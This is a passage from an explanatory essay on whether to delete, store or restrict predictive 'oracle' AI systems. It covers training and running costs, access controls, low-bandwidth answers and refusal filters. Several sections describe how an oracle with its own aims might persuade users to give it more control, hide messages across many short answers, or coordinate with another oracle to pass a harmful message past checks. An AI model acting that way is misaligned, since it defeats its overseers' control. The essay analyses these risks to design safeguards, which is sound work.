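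The delay after a deletion might be longer than the table suggests. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Rivals can also study a model that is on sale and train their own models on its answers, but they would learn little from an oracle that its owner deleted before any outsider had used it. If the oracle relied on an unpublished discovery, reproducing it could take years. If it came from applying more data and computing power to widely used methods, a delay of months seems more likely. That might be long enough to repair a known security flaw, but it is very little time to pass a law or find out whether a predictor can hide its aims.

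### What happens to the cost?

The number of groups that could build or run an oracle also depends on cost. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75 per cent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

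Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If forecasting followed the average, a forecast that costs $8 today would cost about 5 cents in two years. Forecasting costs may not follow it, because the tests did not involve days of news or long web searches. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article suggested that part of the fall might come from investors subsidising AI companies' losses.

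These figures measure the price of running a model, not training one. A rival trying to replace a deleted oracle would first have to pay for training, and the leading companies' costs are rising. According to an estimate on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its computing costs are growing fourfold a year.

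An existing model becomes easier to match over time. Epoch AI notes that better software lets developers train a model to the same level with less computing power. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that the computing power needed to match an existing model may fall 60-fold a year, though one participant in the discussion thought this was too high.

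Even if training costs fell only threefold each year, an oracle that cost $2 billion to train would cost about $74 million to reproduce after three years and $8 million after five. If the number of groups able to build it rose from ten to 50, and each still had an independent 90 per cent chance of refraining, the chance that at least one built it would be 99.5 per cent.

Private individuals could eventually run it too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were at most a year behind the most advanced models.

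### Is deletion pointless if someone else will build one?

Deleting an oracle at least removes the danger from that copy, though rivals may build their own whether or not the owner keeps it. The objection that someone else will build one is therefore an incomplete answer to the case for deletion. An owner who wants to keep the oracle on safety grounds has to show that keeping it would reduce the danger from rival oracles.

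Suppose there is a 61 per cent chance that a rival builds an oracle and, if so, a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, making the overall risk about 12 per cent. If the first owner keeps its oracle and uses it to find defences, the 20 per cent might fall to 15, which would lower the overall risk to about 9 per cent. Keeping and using the oracle is then safer than destroying it only if doing so adds less than about 3 percentage points of risk. An owner who keeps the oracle but never uses it doesn't get this reduction, though it could still use the oracle later.

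The benefit of an oracle could be large if it helped people develop more ambitious AI. In his 2005 reply to Wilson, Bostrom suggested asking an oracle how best to do this, instead of immediately launching a system that might transform the world "and hoping for the best". He also thought it would be easier to specify a goal for an oracle than for an AI meant to improve the world. Its designers could tell it to find the most accurate answer it could in five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources, and to print the result on ten pages. On this view, a group that deletes its oracle out of caution and then builds an agent makes the world more dangerous.

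Companies are now building agents anyway, which weakens this comparison, but asking for advice is still a good idea. If rivals are only months behind, the owner has only those months to get the advice, check it and persuade others to follow it.

### Locking it away instead

If an oracle is withheld, insiders can still use it, and secret use would help a group planning a coup the most. A milder version of this happened in June 2026, when OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to a few organisations that the government had vetted, as described in Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The restriction kept the models away from most criminals, but it also gave the approved organisations a capability that their competitors could not buy.

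An owner worried about insiders could lock them out too by encrypting the parameters and splitting the key among five custodians in different countries, so that any four could unlock the system together. If each custodian has an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt, the chance that at least four become corrupt is about one in 2,200.

This protects only the encrypted copy, so it fails if someone has kept another. The custodians might also stop acting independently in an emergency, when all five could have the same reason to open the vault. The owner may have wanted them to open it in some emergencies, for example if a rival had released a hostile AI and people needed help defending themselves. Deletion rules out such a rescue, but it also prevents frightened custodians from opening the vault when they shouldn't.

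### Would oracles stay oracles?

Some people want to keep oracles because everyone could agree to stop there instead of building more powerful and less safe AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for this in a 2019 LessWrong post that assumed people could build safe and honest oracles. He wrote that somebody will always be tempted to try a more powerful and less safe design, so people will have to agree to stop somewhere. By the time they have oracles, he argued, they can already get new technology and much better advice.

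Byrnes thought this agreement would be easier to enforce than rules on agents. Outside auditors could perhaps check that a highly capable AI did nothing but display its output on a screen, but it would be hard to define how cautious an agent must be. A rogue employee might also remove an agent's restraints with a small code change, while turning an oracle into an agent would probably take more work. In 2022 Byrnes added a note that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

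He was responding to a 2016 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that competition would push people from oracles towards agents. An AI that acts for itself does more, and faster, than one that waits for a person to carry out its suggestions. A trading firm whose staff take 30 seconds to approve each order cannot compete for trades that last a fraction of a second. Each company therefore has a reason to remove the person, even if all the companies would be safer with people in charge.

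A commenter on Byrnes's post added that people can formally remain in charge while losing most of their control. Officials may follow a trusted system's recommendations because nobody blames them for following procedure. If soldiers always fire where a robot reports a sniper, arming the robot removes only a formality. A government could follow Byrnes's rule and still approve every answer automatically.

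Turning an oracle into an agent now looks easier than Byrnes hoped. A simple program can read an oracle's conditional forecasts from a screen and compare them to choose actions. Companies already sell agents widely, so the agreement could apply only to much more capable future systems.

However, Byrnes's point about negotiation is still useful. Governments would probably find it easier to accept a ban on very powerful agents if they could keep the medical and economic benefits of oracles. If they had to destroy both, each would have more to gain from cheating. If Branwen is right, though, letting countries keep their oracles would make the agreement less stable, because each could quickly turn its oracle into an agent.

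### A betting market the Pentagon cancelled

Governments have tried to suppress predictive systems before, though none nearly as capable as the imagined oracle. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was developing the Policy Analysis Market, a prediction market on political, economic and military events in the Middle East. On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, objected that traders could profit from terrorism and assassinations, which the project's website gave as examples of events to bet on. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, before trading had begun.

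The market never opened, but people kept pursuing the idea. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, began funding forecasting tournaments on world events. Tetlock's team won and found many of its superforecasters in the tournaments. By 2026 people could bet on elections and wars on commercial websites, and AI systems were forecasting both.

Cancelling the market also prevented anyone from finding out whether it would have worked. The market was easy to abandon because it had no record of success and few people depended on it. An oracle that was already making money or helping to win elections would have far more defenders.

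### Algorithms a regulator ordered deleted

In December 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy data it had obtained from Facebook through a personality quiz, and any algorithms based on that data. The quiz had collected information about the people who took it and tens of millions of their friends. The company used this information to predict people's personalities so that campaigns could target them with political advertisements.

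The order came too late to stop Cambridge Analytica, which had gone bankrupt the year before. The company had assured Facebook years earlier that it had deleted the data, but journalists reported in 2018 that copies still existed. The basic method was already public, because in 2013 academics had published a way to predict personal traits from Facebook "likes". In 2020 Britain's Information Commissioner concluded that the company had mostly used well-known techniques, and that its predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data it had not used in training.

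The commission has continued to order companies to delete algorithms. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed using customers' photos. Such orders can take away what a company gained by misusing data, which may deter others from doing the same. But they do not stop another company from building a similar predictor with lawfully obtained data.

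### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order inviting AI developers to let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order stated it did not create a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for customers everywhere.

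Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called it a strained reading of the rules, partly because the government had said that potential access to controlled information did not count as releasing it. Legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government had enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

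Anthropic's customers regained access on 1 July, but the government kept considerable influence over which models companies could release. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article from October, Conner (2026) called this a de facto licensing system and pointed out that the administration had still not published the framework behind it.

The episode shows that a government can withdraw a leading AI system within hours if a company within its reach runs the system on its own servers. The method was crude because an order about foreigners also cut off Americans. The withdrawal was reversible only because Anthropic still had the models. If the order had required deletion, Anthropic would have had to train both models again when the government changed its mind.

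If the government had made Anthropic destroy Fable 5 in June, that might not have protected anyone for long, either. Raschka's figures imply that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on the index of general ability, and anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro from 4 November, less than five months after the order. However, the index doesn't measure every dangerous skill, and open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity.

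### Simulated people and confined machines

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also raised moral questions about what happens inside an oracle. A very capable one might predict people's behaviour by simulating them in detail. If those simulations had experiences, running them could cause suffering, and switching them off might amount to killing. Searching for the best option would multiply the number of simulations, so a campaign that tested 1,000 advertisements on 10,000 simulated voters would run ten million.

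Existing digital twins are too crude to cause much concern. The worry applies to a system that would model people far more closely, and nobody knows how detailed a simulation would have to be to matter morally.

The oracle might also matter morally. If it does, confining it to answering questions could wrong it, and destroying it could be worse. Confinement might harm an oracle less if it has no preferences about the effects of its answers, though it could perhaps suffer without such preferences.

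Storing the parameters without running them avoids most of these problems, because a stored file has no experiences and people can decide later what they owe the system. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company existed, partly because it was uncertain about their moral status. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer storage to deletion when the two are about equally safe, but it would be a weak reason to keep an oracle that had a 46 per cent chance of being stolen or misused.

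## Which limited uses have been proposed, and would the limits hold?

Researchers, companies and governments have proposed limiting what questions people can ask an oracle, what answers they receive, who can ask, and what subjects the system is skilled in. Many proposals would also keep the oracle on isolated hardware, which restricts what it can do besides answer questions but not what people do with the answers.

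Three problems could defeat any of these limits. The owner may ignore a rule or write it in their own favour. Users may get a harmful answer by combining answers to harmless questions. A rival may offer similar forecasts with no rules.

### Rules about questions

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested publishing the list of questions in advance and asking the oracle only those that receive 90% approval. They preferred narrow problems with answers people can check and results they can undo.

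By these standards, "How can we build a better bulldozer?" is a good question, because engineers can inspect the design, test one machine against the old model, and go back to the old model if the new one fails. "How should we redesign the world economy?" is a bad question, because nobody could check such a complicated plan in advance, a trial in one town would reveal little about the whole economy, and no government could bring back all the firms and jobs that a failed attempt had destroyed.

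Requiring nine-tenths approval instead of a simple majority can block many more dangerous questions when members may overlook the danger. Suppose each member of a 20-person committee independently has an 80 per cent chance of missing the danger in a question and voting yes. The question would win a simple majority 99.7 per cent of the time, but would get the required 18 votes only 21 per cent of the time. The nine-tenths rule would also block many useful questions. If each member had a 90 per cent chance of approving a useful question, it would pass only 68 per cent of the time.

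Such a high threshold also keeps out most questions that would help one group at another's expense. An opposition party with three of the 20 seats could block a question about how the government can win the next election. But this protection disappears if the owner appoints all 20 members or asks the oracle in private.

Publishing the list makes it harder to hide a harmful purpose behind questions that look harmless. People planning a coup might ask which officers will miss promotion, when the president will next travel abroad, and which barracks will be short of staff in August. Each question could come from a journalist or an army accountant, so a committee that voted on them one at a time might approve them all. Outsiders who saw them together might become suspicious. However, a list written in advance cannot include questions about an unforeseen emergency, and publishing it shows rivals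 what the askers are worried about.

Another way to keep questions narrow would be to build an oracle that is good at only one subject. The 2012 paper objects that this probably wouldn't work for subjects that involve people. To forecast an economy well, a system has to understand what makes people save, panic, trust a government or break a promise. That understanding is also useful in elections, negotiations and persuasion, so a system that is good at economics or politics is probably good at every subject that involves people. An oracle for bulldozers might be narrow, but an oracle for economic policy would have general abilities, and only rules about what people may ask would keep its use narrow.

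### Limiting the length of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke, who also proposed the counterfactual oracle, suggest restricting the answers instead. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list that people have written in advance, such as "yes", "no" and "undetermined". They worry that an oracle with its own aims might write text that persuades or tricks its users into giving it more control, and a short fixed list leaves little room for that.

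A choice between *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The total grows with every answer:

| Form of answer | Most bits in one answer | Most bits in 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 1,000 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 1.58 | 1,585 |
| Probability to the nearest 1 per cent | 6.66 | 6,658 |
| Probability to the nearest 0.1 per cent | 9.97 | 9,967 |

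In principle, 1,585 bits could carry about 200 characters of ordinary computer text, or a couple of sentences. The 10,000 forecasts that an organisation can now buy for $80,000 could carry about 12,000 characters, or several pages, if each gave a probability to the nearest 0.1 per cent. The limit therefore weakens as the oracle answers more questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper, makes the same point, but adds that more detailed answers may mean fewer follow-up questions.

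These figures overstate the danger of hidden messages, which are useless unless someone decodes them. But an oracle can also influence people through the plain meaning of its answers. Yes-or-no answers about 20 major policies select one of more than a million possible combinations. If depositors ask whether their bank will fail, a single "yes" could start a run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle's score depend only on its current answer, because an oracle that also valued later rewards might give a series of answers that were safe individually but dangerous together. They also advise against questions where naming an option makes it much more likely to be correct. If investors ask which of 100 shares will rise most next week and all buy the one the oracle names, its answer causes that share to rise most. A suitable question has the same best answer whether or not the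 oracle responds.

Some useful questions, such as which of 50 research projects a funder should support, have no obvious correct answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, then scoring the oracle on how much better its choice turned out. The funder would have to pay for a second project each time, and judging the results may take years.

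Designers might combine several short answers to get a longer one. Suppose the designers consider any answer of up to five bits safe, which allows 32 options, but engineers have 1,024 possible sites for a well. The engineers could ask one oracle to pick one of 32 districts and another to pick one of 32 sites in that district. This is safe if they can check the first answer before asking for the second. If they can check only the final site, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message, and both could benefit.

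The companion paper also suggests asking several oracles the same question without letting them communicate. A lie would then work only if they all told the same one. But short answers weaken this check. A yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so any two oracles that lie will agree. With 1,001 options, two oracles that chose false answers at random would agree about once in 1,000 times.

A simpler check is to verify a random sample of answers, chosen only after the oracle has answered. If people verify 1,000 answers and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of all the answers are false. That could still be up to 30 false answers in 10,000. The check also works only for questions that people could eventually answer without the oracle, which excludes many of the questions they would most want to ask it.

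Restricting an oracle to short answers is designed to protect people from the oracle itself, and hardly hinders an owner who wants to misuse an honest one. An owner with a numbered list of a million plans can find the one with the best forecast by asking 20 yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the list.

### Withholding dangerous answers

An oracle could instead answer freely unless it predicts that an answer would do harm. The filter that Bengio and colleagues include in Scientist AI works this way. Designers first describe a harmful event in ordinary language. Before the system releases an answer, it estimates the probability of that event if it answers, *p*₁, and if it stays silent, *p*₀. It withholds the answer if

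ln[*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀ ÷ (1 − *p*₀)] ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that the designers choose. The left-hand side is the increase in the log-odds of harm.

Suppose the harmful event is a panic that brings down several banks, and α is 0.1. If publishing a forecast would raise the risk of panic from 2 to 5 per cent, the left-hand side is about 0.95, which is above α, so the system withholds the forecast. If giving the forecast privately to a regulator would raise the risk only from 2 to 2.1 per cent, the left-hand side is about 0.05, which is below α, so the regulator receives it. The rule can therefore allow one use of a forecast and block another, which a list of forbidden questions cannot easily do.

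The rule assumes that not answering is the cautious choice, which is reasonable for a question about weapons but not for one about whether a dam will burst tonight. Bengio and colleagues accept that cases where not answering is risky need a separate analysis.

Refusals can also reveal information. If a plotter asks about 20 officers and the system answers for 19, the refusal suggests there is something important about the twentieth. The designers could avoid this by having the system refuse all questions of that kind, but that would also block the harmless answers.

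Harmless questions can combine into harmful ones, so the system can take a user's earlier questions into account when it estimates the risk. This works only for questions recorded under that user's account. Five people with separate accounts could each ask a fifth of the questions, or one person could use several companies' systems.

Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers to stop many small risks from adding up. If designers allowed 1,000 answers together to double the odds of a disaster, and the increases in log-odds simply added up, each answer could raise the odds by only about 0.07 per cent. No forecaster seems likely to estimate its own effects that precisely. Careless users could also use up a shared budget, leaving nothing for a hospital with an urgent question.

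The same rule could offer some protection against an owner who misuses the oracle. Bengio and colleagues give, as one example of a harmful event, a single actor gaining more than a specified amount of economic or political power. If that actor were the owner, the rule would block answers that helped the owner gain too much power. But whoever controls the program can change the definition of harm or raise the threshold, so an outside body would have to control both.

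### Approving the people who ask

Companies already limit who may use their most capable models, mainly because they fear cyberattacks. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before they could use some of its advanced models in their own software. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for one person to spread suspicious questions over many accounts.

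Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos, which is very good at finding security flaws. Starting in April 2026, it gave an early version to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June it released a version with extra safeguards to everyone (Reuters, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two current products as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

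An oracle's owner could copy this arrangement. Anyone could ask about the weather or house prices, while only approved organisations could ask about bank failures or troop movements. This would keep dangerous answers from most criminals, but approved users could still leak or misuse what they learn. If 150 organisations each gave 20 employees access, and each employee had an independent 0.1 per cent chance a year of leaking or misusing an answer, the chance that at least one did would be 95 per cent. With ten users in total, it would be only 1 per cent. But restricting access this tightly would concentrate power more, because a group of ten is much better placed to use an oracle to seize control.

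Requiring approval also gives power to whoever grants it. When the Trump administration chose who could use GPT-5.6 in June 2026, OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported confusion about the "trusted partner" programme that gives companies early access to the most advanced models. A government with this power over an oracle could approve its political allies and reject newspapers and opposition parties. If the criteria were secret, rejected applicants would struggle to challenge the decision.

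Anthropic's gradual widening of access is an example of staged release. In cybersecurity this has a clear benefit, because defenders who get the model first can repair flaws before attackers find them, and those repairs still protect them after the model is released more widely. A forecast, however, is often valuable only while other people don't have it. A trader who knows an inflation figure two months early can profit at the expense of those who don't, but only until the figure is published. Staged release of an oracle would therefore give the first group an unfair advantage, unless its members could use the answers only for defence. Bank regulators who are barred from trading shares would be a better first group than investment banks.

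### Publishing every forecast

A more radical rule would release every forecast to everyone at the same time. Statistical offices already publish inflation figures this way so that no trader receives them early. By contrast, AI companies generally keep their customers' questions private.

Publishing the oracle's answers would remove much of the advantage of secret access. A campaign that used an oracle to compare 1,000 advertisements would have to show voters the 999 it rejected, and its opponents would learn which messages worked. A government couldn't secretly search for the best way to pressure a neighbour, because the neighbour would see the options too. Rivals might also have less reason to build their own oracle if they could read this one's answers.

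The rule does not stop readers from combining harmless answers, and it gives every reader the full set. It also makes some forecasts more dangerous, such as a bank's risk of failure or a list of the water supply's weakest points. Forecasts about people's health would have to stay private as well. Someone would have to decide which forecasts are dangerous or private, and could use that power to hide politically embarrassing ones.

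An owner could also break the publication rule by running the oracle in secret. Outside inspectors could compare the computing power used with the number of forecasts published, but only on machines they knew about. The rule is therefore good for a public institution that has agreed to inspection, but weak if the owner has a hidden copy.

### Removing a skill during training

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model privately, so limits on who may use it, what they may ask and what answers they may receive stop working. Before publishing, the developer can try to leave a dangerous skill out of the model.

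Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the text and practice tasks used in training, but kept general programming. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of how well models could exploit real software flaws:

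| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the previous model) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open-weight model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. General programming skill is apparently enough for most of these tasks, much as general knowledge of people would be enough for most political forecasts. This supports the doubts about narrow oracles raised in the 2012 paper.

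The method would probably work even less well for forecasting. A developer could remove books about coups to make an oracle bad at predicting them, but the system would still learn about soldiers' pay, unpopular presidents and disputed elections. Removing those subjects too would ruin the forecasts of fighting that an aid agency needs. Current AI forecasters also search the web before they answer, so they could look up much of what the developer left out.

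Users cannot recover a removed skill by asking in smaller steps, which is an advantage over rules about questions. But people who download a model might train some of the skill back in. The method also doesn't restrain the owner. Moonshot trained a version without the removals for comparison, so it had the more dangerous model as well as the one it released.

Anyone who wanted a free model for hacking could choose DeepSeek's rival model, which did better on Moonshot's own test. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, made a similar point about the American government's restrictions on Claude Fable 5. He said an analysis he had reviewed revealed no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). If he was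 right, the restrictions inconvenienced Anthropic's customers without protecting anyone.

Limits on an oracle would protect people only while nobody else offered equally good forecasts without limits. Open-weight models are only months behind, and an owner who sells an oracle's answers may help them catch up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Fable's best answers to train Kimi K3. Rules that kept the answers within a small group would make such copying harder, while publishing every forecast would make it easy.

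### Laws against particular predictions

Governments can also ban a type of prediction, whatever system produces it. A police force that downloads an open-weight model avoids the developer's rules but still has to obey the law.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned selling or using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on an assessment of their personality. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link the person to it. Systems that combine profiling with other evidence remain legal, but the Act classes them as high-risk and imposes requirements such as human oversight.

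The ban would cover a list of likely burglars that software compiled from people's nationalities, addresses and debts. But the word "solely" could let a police force add a little other evidence and claim that the ban no longer applied. The ban covers only predictions of crime, so it would not cover a list of people likely to organise a lawful protest. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore offers little protection against a government that treats its opponents as a threat to national security, which is the kind most likely to misuse an oracle.

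Since 2019, French law has banned reusing the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their jobs, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. A few years earlier, the lawyer Michaël Benesty had published figures showing large differences in how often individual judges rejected appeals against deportation orders. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, partly because profiling judges could encourage people to choose a court based on who sits there.

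The French ban prevents some harm, since lawyers could otherwise use an oracle to find the judge most likely to favour a client. But it also makes a judge's bias harder for the public to discover. A law would worsen the imbalance between powerful and ordinary people if it hid the behaviour of the powerful from forecasters but left the state free to make forecasts about ordinary people.

Questions that seem harmless can also get around the limit. For example, a lawyer might ask how a particular court will rule on a particular morning without naming the judge. If only one judge sits that morning, the forecast may still depend on that judge's record.

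These laws are easiest to enforce when a prediction leaves evidence, such as a police file or an advertised product. French prosecutors can easily find a company that sells predictions about named judges, but they are very unlikely to catch a lawyer who runs an open-weight model at home and tells nobody why she chose one court over another.
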